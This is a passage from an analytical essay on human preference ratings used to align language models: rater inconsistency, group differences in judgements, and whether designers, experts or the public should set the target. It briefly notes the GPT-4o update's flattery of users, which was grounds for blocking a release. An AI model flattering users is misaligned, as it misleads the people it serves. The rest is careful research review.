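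Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate. The median probably comes from a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs in the appendix, which has the same similarity cutoff and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%, though a few prolific and very consistent raters could also produce the gap. They don't explain why the two sets differ so much in size. If the larger one contains many pairs of different replies to the same prompt, a high rate would mostly show that raters could tell the replies apart.

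The better evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
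| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes score the same thing very differently, but not how often, because the analysis left out repeats that people had scored consistently.

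The classification also depends on judgement, because the researchers counted a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into this category, as did seven of the eight factual ones, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that people lack opinions on contested moral questions, the questions that matter most to the paper's argument.

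### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three of the seven PluriHarms pairs asked for the same thing in different words. When a rater scored both prompts in one of these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a version worded as maximising power output. On average, raters scored the second version 15 points lower. Some may not have known enough about reactors to see that the requests were the same, which would make the difference in their scores a factual error.

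In the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. Altogether, 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent, which is a fairer estimate than 35.7%. That estimate still comes from only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse. A follow-up survey found a similar rate of about 13%, but that was two of only 15 participants.

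### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on a prompt. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they used a different measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores on theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores on random sets of prompts of the same size}}$$

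A ratio near 1 means that someone's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores varied less within a theme.

However, a high ratio can also reflect careful judgement. Suppose four prompts about drugs range from a question about side effects to a request for a recipe. One rater gives them all 90 because they are about drugs, while another gives them 10, 30, 60 and 95. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the second rater looks less consistent, although they may have read the prompts more closely.

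The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The drug example suggests another explanation, that people who react mainly to a topic also give high scores to its milder prompts.

To see how this affects small groups of raters, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The paper says that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix reports changes on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). Another 11 changed when the researchers kept only the *inconsistent* half. Together these make about 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change the verdict on some borderline prompts, but the simulation didn't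 include that comparison.

Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, so developers couldn't use a questionnaire to screen for inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Disagreement that depends on who is rating

Random answers wouldn't depend on who gave them, so several studies look for patterns by group or viewpoint. A majority vote can hide such patterns when a group is small. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, who are mostly younger.

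For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans across age and ethnic groups and had them each judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but the remaining 104 still disagreed a great deal.

Agreement also varied by group. White raters were the most likely to share their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. But Latine raters agreed the most by a standard measure of reliability. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others, but say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from noise.

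Their scoring method could create some of that noise. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. A rater who answered "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would label about 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

The crowd's majority also disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Random mistakes wouldn't normally be so one-sided. But the experts also write rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter definition of "unsafe" without having different values.

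*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) tested whether knowing who a rater is helps predict their judgement. In its dataset, five people rated how offensive each text was, from 0 to 4. A model that saw only the text missed an individual's rating by 0.88 points on average. Adding either the rater's demographic information or their answers to a survey about online experiences reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69, a 22% improvement. The model also got 33% better at predicting how widely the five ratings would vary.

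This is good evidence that the disagreement wasn't all random. It is less clear that the model had learned about values, because more than 91% of the combinations of survey answers and demographics were each unique to one rater. The model could have used them to recognise people who habitually give high scores. Adding rater ID numbers didn't help, though Fleisig and colleagues suspect that language models make poor use of such numbers. Most of the original error also remained.

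They argue that if a text might demean a group, the group's members are usually well placed to judge it, because they know the harm best and would suffer it. On this view, the majority can be wrong even when the minority is small. This is a claim about whose judgement should count, which the predictions can't settle.

The PluriHarms data contain similar patterns. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm scores, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from structured interactions between raters and prompts. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues say that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain.

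The small percentages suggest that a developer who knows only a rater's demographic group will often guess that person's judgement wrongly. They don't show that the rest of the disagreement is error, since two people of the same age, education and politics can sincerely disagree about a joke.

### Where offence becomes hate

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined which judgements divide people. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only on whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. If raters had chosen among the three labels at random, the figure would have been 25%.

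This fits the idea that people draw the line between offence and hate in different places. But raters would also often confuse the two categories by mistake, because they are hard to tell apart.

The researchers therefore checked which words raters had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 among pairs who disagreed about hate and offence, about the same as the 0.57 among pairs who gave the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, although almost anyone, even a careless reader, would highlight the slur in a post with only one.

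Muhumuza and colleagues had three raters per post and no demographic information, so they can't tell whether a rater's different threshold reflects culture, a personal reading of the label or noise. The same rater might also apply a different threshold a week later.

The study does show a problem with treating the majority label as fact. A classifier trained on those labels matched them on 80% of posts where raters agreed and 58% where they disagreed. When it was wrong about posts on the line between hate and offence, its confidence still averaged 71%. Training a separate output for each rater and averaging the results lowered that confidence to 50%, but also lowered accuracy on disputed posts. The researchers suggest replacing the labels with a scale from 1 to 5, which should reduce disagreement if people mostly differ over where the cutoff belongs.

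### More than one acceptable answer

Raters may sometimes disagree because a comparison requires them to choose between replies they find equally acceptable. For example, a chatbot could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater might accept either answer, but a comparison records only the one they picked.

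In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable without choosing a winner. Three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of cases. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies won a majority, so a method that kept only the most popular reply would have discarded another that most people accepted.

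The 79% is about what independent ratings would produce, so it doesn't show that raters shared a view about particular replies. They accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If each rater had independently accepted replies at that rate, a majority would have accepted a reply 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such replies. Raters' written reasons are better evidence that some choices were considered. For example, two of three accepted a reply about workplace solidarity with Gaza because it weighed moral principle against career obligations.

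Malaysia also provides clearer evidence of group differences. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 youth survey that split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern. But the chatbot study assigned people to prompts at random and had too few participants to test whether their judgements differed between groups in a similar way.

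### A study that could separate the explanations

None of these studies combines repeated ratings, reworded questions and enough raters from each group. Together, these would let researchers compare how often people agree with themselves and with others. Suppose 60% of raters call a prompt harmful and 40% don't. Two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If people also match their own earlier answer only 52% of the time, researchers can't tell from that answer how one person's view differs from anyone else's. If they match it 95% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people with stable judgements.

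Those people might still be making the same mistake twice, for example because a false answer sounds confident. So the study would need some questions with known answers, and interviews about how people understood the criteria.

| Result | Likely explanation | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| People match themselves no more often than they match others | Carelessness, no opinion, or a weak preference that everyone shares | Average the answers, or drop the question if nobody has a view |
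| Answers are stable until the wording changes | Constructed preferences | Improve the question and rely less on the answers |
| Answers are stable but wrong where the truth is known | Systematic error | Give raters better evidence, or use experts |
| Answers are stable, but people understand the criterion differently | Different questions in raters' minds | Rewrite the instructions |
| Answers are stable, people understand the criterion alike, and they still disagree | Different values | Represent the disagreement, or decide openly whose view prevails |

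Ghafouri and colleagues describe a routine version in which each rater sees 5 to 8% of items again, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. In their full version, people re-rate 20 to 30% of items after one or two weeks, judge both wordings of some items on different days, and explain their reasoning in interviews. Researchers also compare how different groups interpret the same items. The full version would add at least 50% to the cost.

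Comparing groups requires many more raters than most datasets have. *GRASP* (2023), a method for testing whether disagreement follows group lines, uses the DICES dataset because many raters judged every conversation. Even there, each combination of age and ethnicity had fewer than nine raters on average. When nine raters split about evenly on whether a conversation is unsafe, the margin of error on the share who call it unsafe is about 33 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for 100 raters. Combining many conversations makes the averages more precise, but it can hide the topics on which groups differ.

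Researchers could then train three reward models: one on all the ratings, a second without the inconsistent ratings, and a third with the same number of ratings removed at random. They would test each model against the stable judgements of new people. If the second model did no better than the third, filtering out inconsistent ratings would have little practical value.

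## Does it matter who the raters are?

A developer who replaces one group of raters with another may end up with much the same model if most comparisons depend on plain quality, such as whether a reply answers the question. People from different backgrounds will usually make the same choice in those cases. But if many comparisons depend on values, the new raters will choose differently, and training on their choices will produce a different model.

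Both predictions can hold for a single model. Suppose two groups agree on 95 of every 100 prompts and want opposite replies to the other five. A model trained on the first group's choices would suit the second group almost as well, but it would give them the reply they like less whenever the groups disagree. An overall preference score would barely show this, which is one reason InstructGPT's success with held-out raters can't settle whether it matters who the raters are.

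Three claims are easy to confuse: that groups of people rate replies differently, that models' answers resemble some groups' views more than others', and that changing the raters changes the model. The differences between groups' ratings could be too small to affect training. A model's answers could also resemble one group's views because of the text it learned from before anyone rated its replies.

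### How much groups differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They matched their US and UK samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries so that no region would dominate. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

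The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no guidelines on what made a reply good.

In a survey beforehand, participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about the importance of alignment with values, which averaged 54. But these stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular replies.

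Participants' favourite models varied somewhat by region. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Some of this variation is probably chance. Random samples of 100 people spread their support fairly evenly across the top ten models, so small differences in popularity can move a model several places.

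In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower set of judgements. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, many of which were hostile or loaded. The replies came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer in a persona, such as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

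Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of White participants found a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would, and if half of liberals found it emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. Differences on everyday requests are probably smaller, since the researchers chose a divisive subject.

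Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey by researchers at Meta, also found little difference between countries. The polling company YouGov selected its 15,000 participants to represent the populations of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose one of four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing.

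For most prompts, the researchers had selected three of the replies to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. On the first dimension, a participant would score 1 by always picking the secular reply, 0 by always picking the traditional one, and 0.5 by always picking the balanced one.

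Scores in all five countries clustered around the balanced midpoint, with many people well to either side. The dimensions did not account for significant variation between countries. On these prompts and dimensions, a representative sample of Americans would therefore capture much of the variety of an international sample.

Some of the spread within countries may be noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a person's score on each dimension averages roughly seven choices. Even if people picked among the three selected replies at random, about half would score at least 0.14 away from the midpoint.

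### Whose views models resemble

Researchers often test this by giving models questions from opinion surveys and comparing the models' answers with those of different groups. A well-known example is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023). It used US surveys, so it can show a lean towards liberal or educated Americans, but not towards the West as a whole. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, nevertheless cites it as evidence that models' opinions are closest to those of liberal, educated, Western people.

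The general method also has two problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work by Paul Röttger and others found that the values models express in survey answers often don't match those in their ordinary writing. And people's general attitudes may not predict what they want from a chatbot, since a devout person may still prefer a secular answer to a question about travel insurance.

Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by having 21 models reply freely to the prompts participants had seen. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was, for instance, more secular than the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The other 59% preferred replies that were more traditional, or more focused on security, than any of the models tended to give.

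The true gap may be smaller. Each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, while a person's score depends on a handful, so noise alone would put some people outside the models' range. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone chose the fourth reply, which Llama 3.3 had written without any instruction about values. If those replies leaned secular, as the models' replies generally did, leaving them out makes people look more traditional than they were. Zhang and colleagues separately report results that include those choices. But noise doesn't explain why the models' scores fell consistently on one side while people's centred on the balanced reply.

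The result also depends on language. Models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. Chua and colleagues cite research suggesting that multilingual models can stay close to English-speaking culture even when people write to them in other languages, and that preference training can strengthen this tendency.

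None of this shows that raters caused the resemblance. The 21 models came from many developers, who didn't all use the same raters, yet the models' replies leaned the same way. This could be because the models learned from similar web text, because developers give raters similar instructions, or because developers train new models on older models' replies. Raters with similar backgrounds could also contribute. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

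### What raters have to choose from

A rater can only express a preference that the available replies allow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a rater who wants one that draws on their faith has to choose by something else, such as warmth or length, and the comparison doesn't record that preference.

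This often happens with the usual method of generating several replies to a prompt independently. On average, models produced at least one traditional reply in only 15% of sets of four, and at least one survival-oriented reply in 30%. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help. But when the researchers asked a model to write four replies together and to make them "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

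To see how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues simulated raters with very strong values. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the reply that best fitted one value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices and measured how often each trained model's replies fitted the value better than the original model's.

With ordinary replies, the trained models won only about half the time, roughly what you'd expect if training had done nothing. This was true even when the replies came from 21 different models. With replies that a single model had written to be diverse, fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training replies and scored the results, and it matched human labels in only 78 to 86% of test comparisons. But it applied the same standard in every condition, so the large difference in win rates must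 come mainly from the replies.

A developer could therefore replace every rater with someone of very different values and see almost no change in the model. This would be weak evidence that raters' values don't matter, because the new raters might never have had a chance to express theirs.

Meta used the more varied replies to collect a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

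### Changing the raters

PRISM didn't train any models, but it simulated a simpler decision that also depends on who is asked. It drew random groups from its US sample, let each group pick the model it had rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 tended to pick better models than groups of 10. Groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the US population than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

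Models picked by 100 white participants suited the population better on average than those picked by 100 people of all ethnicities, but suited non-white people worse. Since most of the US population is white, a gain for white users can outweigh a loss for everyone else in the average. No choice of model would have pleased everyone, as even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on offer.

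Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of different groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' replies. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. The share of replies that GPT-4o-mini counted as emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

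Ali and colleagues also varied how they used the ratings. They converted the five-point scale to a yes-or-no one, tried several ways of handling disagreement, and replaced DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards replies for scoring above the average of several replies to the same prompt. Each row of the table shows how much less toxic the models were with the first option than with the second.

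| What changed | Options compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or yes-or-no | 0.044 |
| Treatment of disagreement | All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Treatment of disagreement | All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

To compare DPO with GRPO, the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO increased the share of emotionally aware replies by 8.4 percentage points over the untrained models, and GRPO increased it by 2.9.

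In this study, the choice between women and men as raters mattered less than any of the technical choices, though other pairs of groups might differ more. Ali and colleagues also conclude that raters' disagreement is a useful signal for safety, because keeping every rating worked better than a majority vote. But their own results suggest that keeping the disagreement made little difference. Averaging the ratings for each reply also discards the disagreement, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229 from the untrained models' level, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242).

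Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. Each reply had about three raters, who chose from five possible answers, so all three could easily differ. When they did, the researchers chose one of their answers at random. Majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, little more than the 0.146 they got by keeping a single rater's answer. Using only unanimous ratings left far fewer examples to learn from, because raters disagreed on about 85% of replies.

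The differences between groups are also uncertain because GPT-4o-mini scored the models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check on 50 replies, but its idea of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'. If it is closer to liberals', models trained on liberals' ratings will score higher for that reason alone. Conservatives might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings, but no human raters from either group judged the results.

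Participants rated replies drawn at random from a shared pool, so each group's training data also contained different replies. Some groups also supplied few ratings, such as the roughly 690 ratings of emotional awareness from the 138 Black participants. All seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so if one set happened to contain more useful examples, all seven would show the effect. The statistical tests pool results across models and don't measure how much the results would vary with another sample of people from the same group.

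### Instructions, prompts and earlier training

Projects' results can differ because of the instructions raters get, as well as who the raters are. InstructGPT's raters followed detailed instructions, Ali and colleagues gave participants short definitions of each quality, and PRISM's participants used their own standards. Detailed instructions should make people from different backgrounds rate more alike, at least on questions the instructions settle. None of these studies had the same people rate with and without detailed instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

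Ratings also depend on the prompts. In PRISM, Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants anywhere else did. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but a regional difference could still partly reflect what people asked about.

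However, the difference in topics was limited. Groups of similar prompts usually came from a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when participants typed the same question, their preferences differed.

PRISM's participants also gave higher scores to longer replies, and lower scores to refusals and to replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". These features and a few others explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

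Finally, a model may keep much of what it learned before preference training. *Aligning to What?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B for bias against African Americans after training with three preference methods. The researchers looked for openly stated bias and used matched-guise probing, in which a model judges speakers from text in different dialects, so that bias can appear without any mention of race. In most cases, preference training either worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same.

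The researchers conclude that current methods don't fix biases from pretraining. But they varied the training method, not the raters, so their results can't show whether different raters would have reduced the bias. That would also depend on whether the replies differed in ways that let raters object, as it did with the simulated traditional raters.

### Isolating the raters

A fair test would change only the raters. Two groups would judge the same pairs of replies to the same prompts, under the same instructions. Developers would then train a copy of the same starting model on each group's choices, using the same method. The prompts should include both ordinary requests and questions about values, and the replies should differ enough for raters to express their preferences.

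The two groups' models could still differ by chance, so the researchers should also split each group in half at random, train a model on each half, and measure how much those models differ. The difference between the groups' models would be evidence that group membership mattered only if it were larger than the differences within groups. The researchers should repeat the comparison with detailed instructions and with none, to learn how much a developer's guidance overrides raters' own views.

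New people from both groups would then compare the finished models without knowing which was which. If members of each group prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings 60% of the time, the groups want different things, and the choice of raters determines which group the model serves better. If both groups instead prefer the model trained on group A's ratings 60% of the time, group A's raters probably gave better or more consistent judgements, and a developer could use that model for everyone.

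A study like this needs many judgements. With 400 independent comparisons from each group, the margin of error on each percentage would be about five points either way. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 comparisons per group. The researchers should also report results for value-laden prompts separately, so that the more numerous ordinary requests don't obscure them.

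## Who should set the target?

When groups of raters want different things, somebody has to decide which group to ask and how closely to follow its answers. So far, developers have mostly decided this. Experts, the public, users and the raters also have some claim to a say, and the strength of each claim depends partly on what a rating is for.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rater can play. Suppose a rater marks a joke as offensive. She may be standing in for the company's staff, who can't read every joke. Coyne calls this "extension", and if staff think she misapplied their standard, they have no reason to defer to her. She may instead be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what her community finds offensive. Staff can disagree with her, but ignoring what she knows would be irrational. Or she may have authority, as a member of a group that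 represents the population and has a right to settle the question. Staff should then follow the group's decision even if they think it is wrong.

### What each role requires

Each role calls for different raters, questions and checks.

| Role | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own answers | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
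| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Is this true, given what you know?" | See whether raters agree | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions, such as 60% to 40% |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement | By a fair rule, possibly a majority vote |

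By this test, InstructGPT's raters were mostly extending the designers' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues hired people who agreed with them, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne thinks the hiring process partly defeated itself, because they also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could judge, as if raters might know something the designers didn't. This criticism seems too harsh, since Coyne accepts that designers may simply want raters to track a community's standards, and a designer who wouldn't recognise a slur in Tagalog has a good reason to hire someone who would.

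Coyne's complaint about the instructions is stronger. The researchers told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Their worked examples settled some cases, but in others a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply the company's idea of harm, her own or her community's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

Anthropic's first assistant is a better example of ratings used as evidence, since Bai and colleagues let raters interpret the criteria and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne's examples of authority are less convincing. One is jury learning, a 2022 method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. It predicts how each person in a dataset would label a comment and lets a developer choose whose predicted labels count, and in what proportion. The developer still holds the authority, because they can pick the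 jury and change it after seeing the result.

The roles of evidence and authority are compatible. For example, people obey a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Extension conflicts with authority, because representatives can't be independent if the company removes those who disagree with it. A company that combined these two roles could present its own preferences as the public's and appear to have handed over responsibility that it had kept.

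Coyne chooses between the roles by asking what makes an answer right. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so raters should supply evidence about the fact. Whether a word is offensive depends on a community's views, so raters should supply evidence about those views. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, either the designers or the public's representatives may decide. Coyne would let the designers decide the tone of a chatbot's replies, since they own the product and have a reputation to protect, and leave politically controversial questions to the public. Developers would split the rating task along these lines, with separate raters, instructions and checks for each part.

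The GPT-4o update is a problem for this division. Flattery is largely a matter of tone, yet OpenAI later treated it as grounds for blocking a release. A developer deciding whether to hand over a question therefore has to consider who could be hurt as well as whether the question is about style.

Splitting the task also leaves open how much each part should count. If a developer collects binding votes from the public on political questions but gives the score from those votes a twentieth of the weight of user satisfaction, the votes will barely affect the model. Coyne acknowledges the difficulty and replies that any method with a single reward already contains such weights. Someone still has to set them, and that could again be designers, experts or the public.

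### Designers and their written standards

The best argument for letting designers set the target is that someone is then accountable for it. If a company decides how its model behaves, it can't blame contractors for the result. Designers can also write down their standards, whereas a set of comparisons records thousands of choices but few of the reasons for them.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built a training method on this idea in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises its answers in light of a principle, and rewrites them. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of replies, using instructions such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful." These choices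 replace human comparisons about harm, and reinforcement learning proceeds much as it does with human ratings. This is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A constitution makes the designers' choices easier to inspect, but the model still has to interpret its principles. In Coyne's terms, the principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model's sense of a word like "harassing" comes from the enormous body of text it was trained on. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares the model to a judge who must rely on justice, policy or principle when statutes and earlier cases allow several answers.

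It is also unclear how closely models follow each principle, since according to *C3AI* (2025) nobody had yet investigated this. The paper cites an earlier finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones give finer control. A developer that wants to be held to its constitution therefore has a reason to write specific principles and publish tests of each.

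OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a document it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for training, evaluation and governance inside the company, and a reference point for critics outside it. One version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. Under this ranking, a user's intention, which Ouyang and colleagues took as their target, counts only within limits set by OpenAI and those businesses.

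Publishing such a document helps even people who dislike its contents. As Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it lets outsiders tell whether a bad reply was intended or a failure, and ask for specific changes. They can do neither when the standard exists only in raters' choices.

The main objection is that nobody outside the company gave designers this power. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined how openly they use it by checking public documents against ten questions for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All six used some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but for half of them, the documents didn't identify who had chosen these objectives. The documents also rarely explained what should happen when objectives conflict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had described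 their early methods in detail, but their later reports gave much less. Only Anthropic had published any of the human comparisons for the surveyed models, about 160,000 of them.

Chalkidis describes the result as "corporate alignment" because the criteria mainly cover what a company needs to sell a useful and safe product. The survey can't show what companies do but don't report. It also concentrates on technical reports, so it gives little weight to the Model Spec, which is more explicit about objectives. But the Spec doesn't remove the worry that companies have appointed themselves to set the target. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out the company's own definition and measure of political bias. Coyne would let the public decide questions of this sort.

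### What human ratings still do

If models can compare replies, developers may no longer need many human raters. The documents that Chalkidis surveyed suggest that raters' share of the work has shrunk. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. A year later, it reported that most of the training data for Llama 3 was model-generated. Developers also rely more on automatic checks for mathematics and code.

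But human ratings were still in use in 2025. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 says that data workers select preferred outputs to train its models, evaluate outputs on many criteria and try to provoke unsafe replies. Chalkidis found a similar statement for Claude 4, released in May 2025. Meta's description of Llama 4 mentions human-generated data from outside suppliers. OpenAI has disclosed that it trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and that a reasoning model it used to apply the Model Spec had earlier learned from human preference data. None of these statements discloses how many ratings were used or how much they affected the model, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether their influence is now large or small.

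The shift towards AI feedback gives more influence to the people who write the principles. A badly phrased principle can affect every comparison that a model makes with it, while a rater who misjudges one pair of replies adds only one bad comparison to the data.

### What experts can settle

Suppose a woman with diabetes asks a chatbot whether she can fast during Ramadan. A doctor can say how fasting is likely to affect her blood sugar, and a scholar of Islamic law can explain which exemptions apply to people who are ill. A typical rater may know neither, so developers should give experts the final say on whether the chatbot's claims are accurate.

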